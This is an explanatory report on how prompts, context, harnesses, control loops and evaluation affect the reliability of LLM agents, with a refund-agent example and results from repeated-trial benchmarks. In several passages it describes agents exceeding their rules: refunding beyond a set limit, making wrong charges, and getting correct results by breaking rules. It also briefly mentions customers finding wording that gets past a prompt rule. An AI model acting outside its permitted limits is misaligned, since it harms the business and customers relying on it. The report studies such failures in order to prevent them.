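# What prompts, context, harnesses, control loops and evaluation each contribute to the reliability of LLM agents

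## The parts of an agent and the five kinds of engineering

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) together with software that chooses the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and decides when the work stops. Companies use agents to write and repair code, answer customers, search the web and operate other programs. An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail at it on the next attempt. To prevent this, builders rewrite the instructions (prompt engineering), select what the model receives at each step (context engineering), change the tools and permissions around it (harness engineering), set rules for continuing and stopping (loop engineering) and run tests between versions (evaluation). Although these names are common, builders disagree about where each kind of work begins and which does most for reliability. Most of the vocabulary and evidence comes from coding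 agents.

### How an agent runs

The model is a function from text to text and keeps nothing between calls. Anything that looks like memory comes from the *harness*, the software around the model that lets it act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness keeps a list of messages, which starts with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request. It sends the whole list to the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request for an action such as running a shell command. The harness executes the tool call, appends the call and its result to the list, and sends the whole list again. This cycle is the *agent loop*. In Codex it ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

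Agents that don't work with code run on the same cycle. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a support agent that has to verify a customer's identity, refund no more than 100 dollars and send a confirmation. Suppose a customer tells such an agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the 80 dollars back. The harness sends the model a system prompt (the builder's standing instructions, including "refund at most 100 dollars, and only after checking identity"), descriptions of three tools, and the customer's message. The model returns a call to `verify_identity` with the customer's e-mail address and order number. The harness looks up the order, confirms that the two match and adds the result to the conversation. It then calls the model a second time with everything it sent before, plus the `verify_identity` call and its result. The model returns a call to `process_refund`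 for 80 dollars, and the harness passes this to the payment system, which issues the refund. On the third model call, the model returns a call to `send_confirmation`. On the fourth, it returns a message telling the customer that the refund is on its way, and the run ends because that message contains no tool call.

At the fourth call, the list was the model's only record of the earlier three. The model's *context* is everything it receives at one call, and the *prompt* is the part that someone wrote in advance as instructions. The *trajectory* is the full record of the run, including every message, call and result. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the *outcome*, which is the state of the world when the run ends. The closing sentence about the refund is part of the trajectory, but only a row in the payment system's records shows that the customer got the money.

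Because each call resends the list, the total number of tokens sent grows faster than the number of calls. If the first call holds *s* tokens (words or pieces of words) and each step adds *a*, then *n* calls send *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 500 per step, the refund run sends 11,000. A run of 100 calls sends about 2.7 million, and its last call holds 51,500. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation, as Bolin explains, but cached tokens still count toward the *context window*, the most tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. When the list nears that limit, the harness has to replace older messages with a summary or delete some of them, which builders call *compaction*.

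### Five places to make a change

Now suppose the kettle cost 140 dollars and the customer insists on a full refund. In the agent described so far, the only safeguard against a `process_refund` call for 140 is one sentence in the system prompt. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) observes that a prompt can encourage the model to be careful but cannot by itself enforce a permission or undo an action. A builder who wants the limit to hold can work in any of five *layers*.

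| Layer | What the builder changes | The refund limit in that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording of instructions written in advance | State the limit more plainly, or add an example of a refusal |
| Context | Which messages, files and results the model receives at each call, and in what form | Keep the identity result and the sum already refunded in the input, however long the conversation gets |
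| Harness | Tools, the systems they reach, stored state, permissions | Make `process_refund` reject amounts over 100 and customers who have not passed the identity check |
| Loop | When the model gets another call; when work stops, restarts or goes to a person | After a rejected refund, allow one more attempt, then pass the case to a member of staff |
| Evaluation | Test tasks, repeated attempts, scoring | Simulate customers who demand 140 dollars and read the refund records afterwards |

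The prompt, context, harness and loop all act during a run. Evaluation happens between runs, and the agent stays the same until a builder reads the result and changes something. In Anthropic's sketch, the limit appears in a test that requires a call to `process_refund` with an amount of at most 100. This test would catch a 140-dollar refund during development but wouldn't stop one after deployment.

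Anthropic gives clear definitions of the terms used in evaluation. A *task* is a test with defined inputs and a success criterion, a *trial* is one attempt at it, and a *grader* is the logic that scores the attempt. The *evaluation harness* is the software that runs tasks, records trials and scores them, and it is separate from the agent's own harness. Because a model's output varies between trials, builders repeat each task and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k do.

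A builder cannot tell from scores alone which layer to repair. *Failure attribution* means identifying the step or layer that caused a run to fail. One method is *ablation*, in which the builder removes or changes one component, holds the rest fixed and measures again. Another is *counterfactual replay*, in which the builder restores a run to an earlier state, changes one thing and runs it forward. If the refund agent paid out 140 dollars, the builder might restart the run just before the payment with the identity result back in the context.

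### How the names arose

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates prompt engineering to 2022 to 2024. Most applications then asked a model for one classification or one piece of text, so the wording of the request was the main thing a builder could improve. Willison (2025), a programmer who had defended the term, conceded on his weblog on 27 June 2025 that most people took it to mean typing things into a chatbot. He welcomed the replacement *context engineering*, which Shopify's chief executive Tobi Lütke and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had both just endorsed. That September, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* distinguished the two terms. Prompt engineering means writing and organising instructions, while context engineering means choosing all the tokens for a call. An agent in a loop keeps producing new material, so a builder's system has to make that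 choice again at every call.

de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces "harness" from the Old French *harneis*, meaning armour and war gear, to the straps that tie a draught animal to a cart, and then to the test harness of software engineering and the evaluation harness of machine learning. The term *harness engineering* dates from February 2026. On 5 February the developer Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, used it for his habit of building something to prevent a repeat whenever an agent made a mistake. Six days later Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, described a team at OpenAI that had produced about a million lines of software without typing any code by hand. The post spread the term, though its body uses "harness" only in the phrase "evaluation harnesses", which is the older sense. An early commentary on the software site martinfowler.com, *Harness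 Engineering*, suggested that the title may have been an afterthought borrowed from Hashimoto. In July the same site's *Fragments* (2026) reported a whole session on harness engineering at a software development retreat, although nobody at the previous retreat, early in the year, had heard of the subject.

*Loop engineering* came next, and Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, trace it to a few days in June 2026. In an interview published on 2 June, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that he no longer prompted Claude himself but wrote loops that did. On 7 June the developer Peter Steinberger posted similar advice, and Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, named the practice the same day, defining it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". The loop is an *outer loop*, a program that starts, checks and restarts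 whole agent runs without a person typing each instruction. People had written such programs before the practice had a name. In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a one-line shell script that restarts Claude Code indefinitely with the same prompt and an empty context, while progress is saved in files on disk.

### Where the definitions conflict

*The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) gives the widest definition of a harness, using the equation Agent = Model + Harness. The harness is everything in the agent except the model, including system prompts, tool descriptions, the file system, the code that compacts the list and the code that intercepts an attempt to finish. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) use the same equation.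 The survey divides the harness into six components, including a context manager and a control loop, while other writers count seven. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer who describes the harness as "the collection of instructions and tools".

The equation clearly separates a model's weights from the code around them. But it makes prompt engineering and context engineering branches of harness engineering, so it is pointless to ask whether a fault lies in the prompt or in the harness. It also affects how results should be interpreted. Trivedy reports that his company, LangChain, moved its coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks at the command line, "by only changing the harness". Because a harness in Trivedy's sense includes the system prompt, the gain could have come from better tools, better instructions or both.

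Other writers nest the terms. Lulla and colleagues order them by the unit each one governs, from one instruction to one model call, one agent loop and repeated agent loops, with each level containing the one before. *EvoAgent* (2026) cites a similar scheme with three levels, and Osmani puts loop engineering "one floor above the harness". Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) also nests the parts, drawing them as circles, but sorts them by who builds them. The model is in the middle, surrounded by the harness that the coding agent's maker supplies and then by the harness that the user adds. Nesting matches how the parts fit together, because a system prompt is part of the context and the harness assembles that context. But nesting alone isn't enough to sort changes, because a sentence in the system prompt falls inside every level. A builder still needs another rule,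 such as choosing the innermost level that contains the change.

Other papers treat the layers as separate jobs. In *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), the harness determines what an agent can do and the loop determines how it proceeds. In its example, when a test fails, the harness returns the failure log, and the loop determines whether to revise the code, look at a dependency, go back to an earlier state, ask for help or give up. The distinction is useful, but the example is flawed, because in an agent like Codex the model chooses between revising the code and looking at a dependency, and the loop only gives it another call in which to choose. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) includes more in the harness. It treats the internal cycle of model and tools as the harness's engine, and uses "loop engineering" only for the specification that a person writes and hands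 to the harness.

Two sources from builders contradict each other on whether the agent loop belongs to the harness. Cloudflare's *Harnesses* defines a harness as the loop that turns a single model call into an agent. *Harnesses are Situated Agents* (Breunig, 2026) assigns the system prompt and the core loop to the agent and calls everything beyond them the harness: the session, the repository, the memory, the team and the organisation's policies. Breunig's harness still determines what ends up in the context and how the loop runs, so the two accounts differ more about which parts to call the harness than about how those parts work.

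Some argue that the newer names relabel old practice. Kim (2026), in *You've Been Doing Harness Engineering All Along*, recalls that heavy users of chatbots were saving project notes in text files before any tool had a standard name for such a file. Hashimoto was ready to drop the term he coined if a better-known one turned up. Lulla and colleagues found developers calling loops "a renamed cron job", after the Unix program that starts tasks on a schedule. They cite an investigation, based on roughly 210 replies from practitioners, in which most concrete examples were schedules and event triggers. They also searched 36,710 software repositories and found autonomous agent loops in 217, about 0.6 percent. One commenter they quote replied that even if the schedule is old, the agent it starts is new and does not behave the same way twice, so it needs guardrails that an ordinary scheduled script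 does not.

The sceptical view is mostly right about the history, and it is a fair answer to anyone selling loop engineering as a new discipline. But the distinction still matters in practice. Someone whose agent has just refunded 140 dollars has to decide whether to edit a sentence in the prompt or a function in the code, and the two repairs have different chances of working.

### Hard cases

A **tool description** is the text that explains to the model what a tool does and which arguments it takes. Trivedy lists both the tool and its description under harness, but Codex sends its tool descriptions to the model along with the instructions, and the model reads both as text. In the refund agent, adding "for amounts up to 100 dollars" to the description of `process_refund` is a prompt change, because the model receives a new sentence but the function will still pay out 140 dollars if called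 with that amount. Making the function reject such a call is a harness change. A maximum written into the formal list of arguments is part of the harness if code checks the value before the payment goes out, and part of the prompt otherwise. The same distinction applies to the checks that Lopopolo's team wrote to reject badly structured code. The checks are part of the harness, but the wording of their error messages, which explains to the model how to repair the code, is part of the prompt.

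A **file of project instructions**, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, has been placed in nearly every category. Hashimoto's first example of harness engineering is adding a line to such a file, which he also describes as "better implicit prompting". Lulla and colleagues give the file as an example of context engineering. Böckeler counts it among the guides that a user's harness supplies before the agent acts. These classifications differ because they concern different operations on the file. Rewording a line changes the prompt, while deciding how much of the file the model receives, and when, changes the context. Lopopolo's team replaced one giant file with about 100 lines that point to longer documents. When a written rule didn't work reliably, the team moved it into code, making it part of the harness. Some agents also edit the file themselves. Text saved by an agent in an earlier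 run is stored state, and loading it into a new run changes the context, even if the text sits next to the builder's instructions.

A **summary written by the model** is best treated as context, even though no builder wrote it. When the message list grows too long, Claude Code asks the model to summarise it. According to Anthropic, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Trivedy classes this as harness because code triggers it, but the tools, permissions and stopping rule stay the same, and only the material in later calls changes. If a summary of a long support conversation leaves out that the identity check failed, the next call goes wrong because it lacks that fact, which is a context failure. The request to summarise is itself a written instruction, so editing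 it could be called a prompt change. It is more useful to judge the edit by its effect on the calls that do the customer's task, and it only changes which facts those calls contain.

A **check before the agent finishes** could be labelled harness, loop or evaluation. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes two such checks. Hermes has a guard that can veto the agent's attempt to stop. OpenHands can run a second model to judge each finished run, and the verdict either sends the agent back to work or ends the job. The study counts both as parts of the harness that exist only to wrap a second, outer loop around the agent's own cycle. They also resemble graders, but timing separates them from evaluation. De Macedo uses the same criterion to distinguish an agent harness, which acts while the task is going on, from an evaluation harness. A test suite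 is part of the loop when it sends the agent back to work, but running the same suite afterwards to produce a score for the builder is evaluation. An outer loop starts after a run has ended, but its verdict still determines whether the job continues.

Another reason to keep the loop and harness separate for the refund agent is that a check at the end of the run can detect a 140 dollar payment only after the money has gone, while a limit inside `process_refund` acts before the payment. Coding agents usually work on a copy of the files, so if a late check finds a mistake, the agent only has to try again.

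### A rule for classifying a change

Almost any change to an agent eventually alters the context, because a different tool result or an extra attempt gets added to it. A change is therefore better classified by the first difference it makes to a run than by its last visible effect. We can find that difference by imagining the same run with and without the change, assuming the model returns the same outputs until something else differs.

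- If they never come apart, and only the tasks, the records or the scores differ, the change belongs to **evaluation**.
- If the model's input differs in the wording of instructions that someone wrote in advance, it is a **prompt** change.
- If the input differs in what the harness selected, ordered, shortened or left out, it is a **context** change.
- If the input is the same but a tool call does something different, reaches a different system or meets a refusal, it is a **harness** change.
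- If one run stops, retries, restarts or goes to a person where the other does not, it is a **loop** change.

In this report, "harness" still means all the software around the model. The "harness layer" is only the tools, environment, state and permissions, because wording, context selection and control flow have their own headings.

Many real changes belong to both layers. Hashimoto usually paired a new script with a new line in `AGENTS.md` so that the agent would know the script existed, and a new tool always comes with a description. Testing the code and text together measures their joint effect. To learn what each contributes, a builder has to vary them one at a time.

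## What reliability means for an agent

To learn what one layer contributes, a builder needs a measure for comparing versions of the agent. Most published results give the average success rate, the share of all attempts that succeed. The owner of the refund agent can use an average of 75 percent to predict roughly how many requests will go wrong, but not whether the same request would succeed twice.

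### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test code generators use pass@k, which requires only one of k attempts to succeed, because unit tests can pick out the attempt that works. A refund agent can't discard failed attempts this way, because each one can move real money. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark with simulated retail and airline customers, introduced pass^k for this kind of work, which requires all k attempts to succeed.

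Suppose an agent succeeds in 75 percent of its trials, and repeated trials of a task are independent. If every task is equally hard, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98 percent, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42 percent, as Anthropic also calculates. If the agent always passes half the tasks and passes each of the others half the time, its average is still 75 percent, but pass^3 is (1 + 0.5³)/2, or 56 percent.

| Where the 75% comes from | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^10 |
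|---|---|---|---|
| Every task passes 75% of the time | 98% | 42% | 6% |
| Half the tasks always pass, half pass half the time | 94% | 56% | 50% |
| Three quarters always pass, a quarter never do | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The average success rate does not determine which row an agent belongs to. A task with success rate *p* has a chance *p*ᵏ of passing k times in a row, and pass^k is the mean of these powers over all tasks. For two trials, it equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance of the success rates between tasks. So if two agents have the same average, the one whose failures are concentrated in fewer tasks repeats its successes more often. If half of the tasks always pass, pass^k never drops below 50 percent. Anthropic writes that it falls to 0 percent by the tenth trial, which is roughly true if all tasks are equally hard.

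Averaging over many tasks can also make an erratic agent look steady. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, Claude Fable 5.1's overall score varied by only 0.4 points from run to run, less than any other model's. Its scores on individual tasks varied the most of any model, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, but these variations cancelled out in the average.

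To estimate pass^k, a builder runs each task *n* times, counts the *c* successes and calculates the share of all groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. For example, ten trials contain 120 groups of three. If eight trials succeed, 56 of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 47 percent. Cubing the observed 80 percent success rate gives 51 percent, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

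### Results from repeated trials

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and staff support. Every model had the same prompts and tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 had nearly the same average, 58.3 and 57.4 percent. But GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks on all 20 trials and 147 on none, while Kimi-K3 passed 68 on all 20 and 31 on none. The simulated customer's wording changed between trials, so the counts reflect both the agent's own variation and its sensitivity to that wording.

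These two agents need different fixes. With GPT-6 Astra, the owner can identify the kinds of request that fail and send them to a person. Kimi-K3 might fail on almost any request, but retrying often works, provided that failed attempts can be detected and undone.

Coding agents show a similar split. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 of the *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tasks, against 9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra.

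*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with the same simple harness on 467 tasks that involve calls to web services. The share of tasks a model completed at least once in five trials (pass@5) ranged only from 85.4 to 92.3 percent, while the share it completed in all five (pass^5) ranged from 42.2 to 86.1 percent. Most of the difference between the models was therefore in how consistently they completed tasks they were able to do.

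A single pass is therefore weak evidence of reliability. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of them every time. An agent's worst run can also score far below its mean. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had eight models collect trade records from a deliberately faulty data service and scored each result from 0 to 1. GPT-4o ranked fifth by mean score but got 0 in its worst case, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

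### Errors over many steps

A similar calculation applies to the steps within one run. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right and the steps are independent, the chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To finish 90 percent of such runs without an error, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9 percent of the time.

This calculation treats every error as final, but agents recover from some. A model that looks up an order under a misspelt name can read "no results" and search again. If an agent repaired nine out of ten errors, only one step in a thousand would leave an unrepaired error, and 90 percent of the 100-step runs would succeed. Checks during a run reduce compounding by helping the agent repair errors. Errors can also make later errors more likely. For example, a wrong order number stays in the message list, and the model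 reads it again at every call.

Wan and colleagues tested the independence assumption by building chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks and also giving the models each subtask alone. Multiplying the separate pass rates predicted that 41.4 percent of the 20-subtask runs would succeed, but 74.4 percent did. (Both figures exclude two groups of chains containing many that no model passed.) Part of the gap arises because the grading checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask, so the chains were shorter in practice than 20 subtasks would suggest. The failures were also unevenly spread. In 77 percent of the failed runs, the agent had put the data into the correct state but then delivered a wrong or incomplete answer, and nearly all of these cases came from two of the nine simulated environments. The 37 percent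 figure therefore illustrates the danger of uncorrected errors, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

Some errors also recur from one attempt to the next. GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks 20 times each. Most of these tasks were possible, since Kimi-K3 passed at least 116 of them at least once, but running GPT-6 Astra on them again unchanged would be unlikely to help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, provides weaker evidence. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts, but frequent random errors could also produce that result.

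### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that agents don't yet fit this definition, because nobody can list in advance all the requests, tools and websites an agent will encounter, and because an agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule. They propose four dimensions of reliability, based on what industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing measure.

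| Dimension | What it covers | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar actions and similar cost when the agent repeats a task | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Success despite faulty tools, changed data formats or a reworded request | Success rate under each disturbance, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent's own rating, from 0 to 100, after each task |
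| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results | Another model reads the trajectory and grades violations |

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" differently, to mean whether a ranking of models would stay the same with other tasks or another harness.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by giving each task a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that passes half the time scores 0. An agent with a 75 percent average would score 0.25 if it passed each task 75 percent of the time, but 1 if it always passed three quarters of the tasks and always failed the rest. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The outcome consistency figures in an earlier preprint are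 too low because a mistake in the formula gave every task with mixed results a 0.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models answered 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and attempted 26 airline tasks with verified grading from *τ-bench*. Where possible, they ran with the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, set to zero, so ordinary use may be less consistent than the results suggest.

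Most models handled faulty tools and changed formats well, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the task. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Rule violations became rarer, and on the airline tasks the most common kind was still wrong charges and refunds.

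The good result for faulty tools comes from comparing average success rates, which can hide a loss of consistency. When *Claw-Eval* (2026) raised the rate of injected errors from 0 to 60 percent for three models, their pass@3 hardly changed but their pass^3 dropped sharply, meaning that the agents could still do the tasks, but less dependably.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, shows accuracy ranging from 16.7 to 80.0 percent. Overall reliability, the mean of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability,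 ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The contrast results partly from how the scores work. Every agent had a robustness score of at least 0.84, which left little room for improvement. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency because it failed most tasks every time, so a better model could easily have scored lower. Predictability rose the most, from 0.43 to 0.84, but it isn't independent of accuracy, since an agent that always claimed to be certain would get a predictability score equal to its success rate. The four most accurate agents did score higher for outcome consistency (0.81 to 0.87) than all the others. The measurements support the narrower conclusion that accuracy is a poor guide to the other properties.

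Later results support the same conclusion, and some are more encouraging. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4 percent and passed 128 tasks on every trial. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 58.3 percent but passed 231 on every trial. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed 241 on every trial, compared with 70 for Claude Opus 4.6, although its average had also doubled. Progress was uneven, as GPT-5.6-sol passed only 82 on every trial.

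### What each layer could change

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark, so their results compare models but don't show how much a builder could gain by changing anything else. Zhang and colleagues found that switching between the four harnesses supplied with *τ-bench* changed one model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Changing the **prompt** could plausibly affect robustness to wording, and also predictability if the new prompt asks the model to report doubts. For the refund agent, a clearer sentence about the 100-dollar limit might get the agent to follow the limit on all 20 trials, or only on more of them than before.

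Changing the **context** could affect consistency, especially in long runs. If compaction keeps the result of the identity check in one run and drops it in the next, the agent may handle the same request differently. Does keeping such facts in every call raise pass^k more than the average success rate?

A **harness** change has the most direct effect on severity, because a limit inside `process_refund` caps each payment. Code that retries a failed connection could also make the agent more robust to faulty tools. It is less clear whether limits and permissions help the agent complete more tasks or only make its failures less severe.

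Changing the loop could make an agent pass almost every time on tasks it now passes only sometimes. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) added a loop for correcting mistakes to a fixed, minimal harness and ran it on the 161 tasks of *Claw-Eval*. The share of tasks passed at least once in three attempts (pass@3) rose from 73.9 to 80.7 percent, while the share passed on all three (pass^3) rose from 51.6 to 64.6 percent, so the gain in consistency was almost twice as large. A loop that only retries can't do much for tasks that fail every time, which leaves open what new information an extra attempt needs.

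**Evaluation** determines which of these dimensions a builder can see. With one trial per task, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 would have looked equally good.

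## Prompts: what written instructions can and cannot do

The prompt is the easiest layer to change, because a builder edits it in ordinary language and can try the new version at once. Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, prints a complete short one. It tells a model that it is an agent playing puzzles on a grid, lists six numbered actions, states the objective of the current puzzle and asks for a single number in reply. Prompts for working agents are longer. The agent instructions collected in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and contain about 12 constraints each. A prompt for the refund agent could have these parts:

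| Part | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Role | "You handle refund requests for a shop that sells kitchen equipment." |
| Rules | "Refund at most 100 dollars, and only after checking identity." |
| Task statement | "Resolve the customer's request, then send a confirmation." |
| Examples | A sample conversation in which the agent declines to refund 140 dollars and offers to pass the case to a member of staff |
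| Standing instructions | The shop's returns policy, which the harness loads into every run (in a coding agent, a file such as `AGENTS.md`) |

### An instruction changes a probability

A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and, in most settings, sampling from those probabilities. Putting "refund at most 100 dollars" in the prompt changes the probabilities so that a `process_refund` call for 140 dollars is much less likely, but the model can still produce one.

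Suppose the shop gets 200 requests a day for refunds above the limit, and the agent follows the rule in 99.5 percent of them. It would then make one wrong refund a day on average. If the requests are independent, about 37 percent of days (0.995²⁰⁰) would pass without a mistake. Better wording that raises compliance to 99.9 percent would reduce the mistakes to an average of one every five days. A 95 percent chance of a full year without a mistake would require an error rate of no more than about one in 1.4 million requests.

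Rates like these are also hard to measure. An agent that follows the rule 99.5 percent of the time has a 61 percent chance of passing 100 test requests in a row. A builder would need about 600 passes without a failure to be 95 percent confident that compliance is at least 99.5 percent, and that estimate would apply only to customers like those in the test. Compliance may be lower with real customers, since one who discovers a wording that gets past the rule can use it again.

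One failure a day is harmless if the rule is to greet customers by name. If the rule protects money, the builder can enforce it in the harness code.

### What happens as rules accumulate

If an agent follows each of 12 rules 95 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all 12 only 54 percent of the time. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva tested 14 models on writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints and found that failures were close to independent. The models did not reliably follow more than five or six constraints.

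Rules can also become harder to follow when a prompt contains several of them. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept to a limit on characters per line of code 99 and 97 percent of the time when it was the only instruction, but 20 and 2 percent of the time alongside five others. Those models are old and the example is extreme, but *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) also found that compliance falls as instructions are added, and that conflict between them explains an important part of the decline. The refund agent would face such a conflict if its prompt included both "settle every complaint in your first reply" and "check identity before any refund".

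*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested newer models by asking for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word count, a required closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table gives the share of essays that followed all of them.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
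| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

If Claude Sonnet 5 broke each rule independently and at a constant rate, its result with 10 rules would imply 77 percent with 40, more than three times what Eliav measured. The added rules were of the easier kind, which require or forbid a word. Some of them may have competed for space, since every required word takes up part of a short essay.

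A rerun of an older test seems to contradict these figures. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. When the list had 500 words, the most tested, the best model included 68 percent of them. In 2026, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, published by Arize, which sells monitoring tools for agents, repeated the test with longer lists. GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of a list of 2,000.

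Both results can be right, because Arize counted the share of rules followed and Eliav counted only perfect essays. A report that includes 99 percent of 5,000 required words still breaks 50 rules. For an agent that moves money, the share of perfect runs usually matters more. Arize concludes that builders can now write very long, detailed prompts, which is reasonable for lists of simple, separate items. It is less safe for rules that relate one part of the output to another, since Vasileva found that compliance with these rules fell 2.4 times as fast as compliance with rules about single words.

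*Instruction Capacity* (2026) proposes measuring how many rules a model can follow at once while meeting a chosen success rate, which would let builders compare models directly. On a word-replacement task, the older GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 rules with a 95 percent success rate.

### Instruction files in coding agents

Those experiments scored single responses. Researchers studying whether instructions improve work over many steps have mostly looked at coding agents and the `AGENTS.md` files developers write for them. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a study from ETH Zurich, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted every task once with no file, once with a file it had generated and once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests.

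| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average by about two points and the generated files lowered it by about two, but neither difference was statistically significant. On 300 further tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of bugs in popular projects, generated files lowered the average by half a point. The paper's first version claimed that such files tend to reduce success, but the revised version concludes that they have no significant effect.

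The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on the new tasks. For the developers' files, the paper's text gives 19 percent as the largest increase, but according to the costs it lists, 19 percent is the average. With GPT-5.2, the cost rose from 38 to 54 cents a task.

The agents acted on the files. When a file mentioned the package tool `uv`, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project. The instructions changed the agents' behaviour a great deal but seldom turned a failure into a success. Removing the advice on testing from the generated files cut GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks from 47 to 37 cents without a significant change in accuracy.

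An instruction file is more likely to help if it contains information the agent can't find elsewhere. After the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects, generated instruction files raised success by 2.7 percent on average for the three models they retested.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with later models. Over 288 runs, Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its attempts without the file and 55.6 percent with it, while Codex passed 58.8 percent without it and 56.9 percent with it. The study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that it would have needed at least 120 to reliably detect a ten-point difference. In the near misses Khatri inspected, the agents had usually chosen the wrong design or made a mistake in the code, which no fact in the file would have prevented. In one project, the file warned that the full test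 suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23 percent sooner. That comparison covers only five tasks, but the time saved is the kind of benefit one would expect from a good instruction file.

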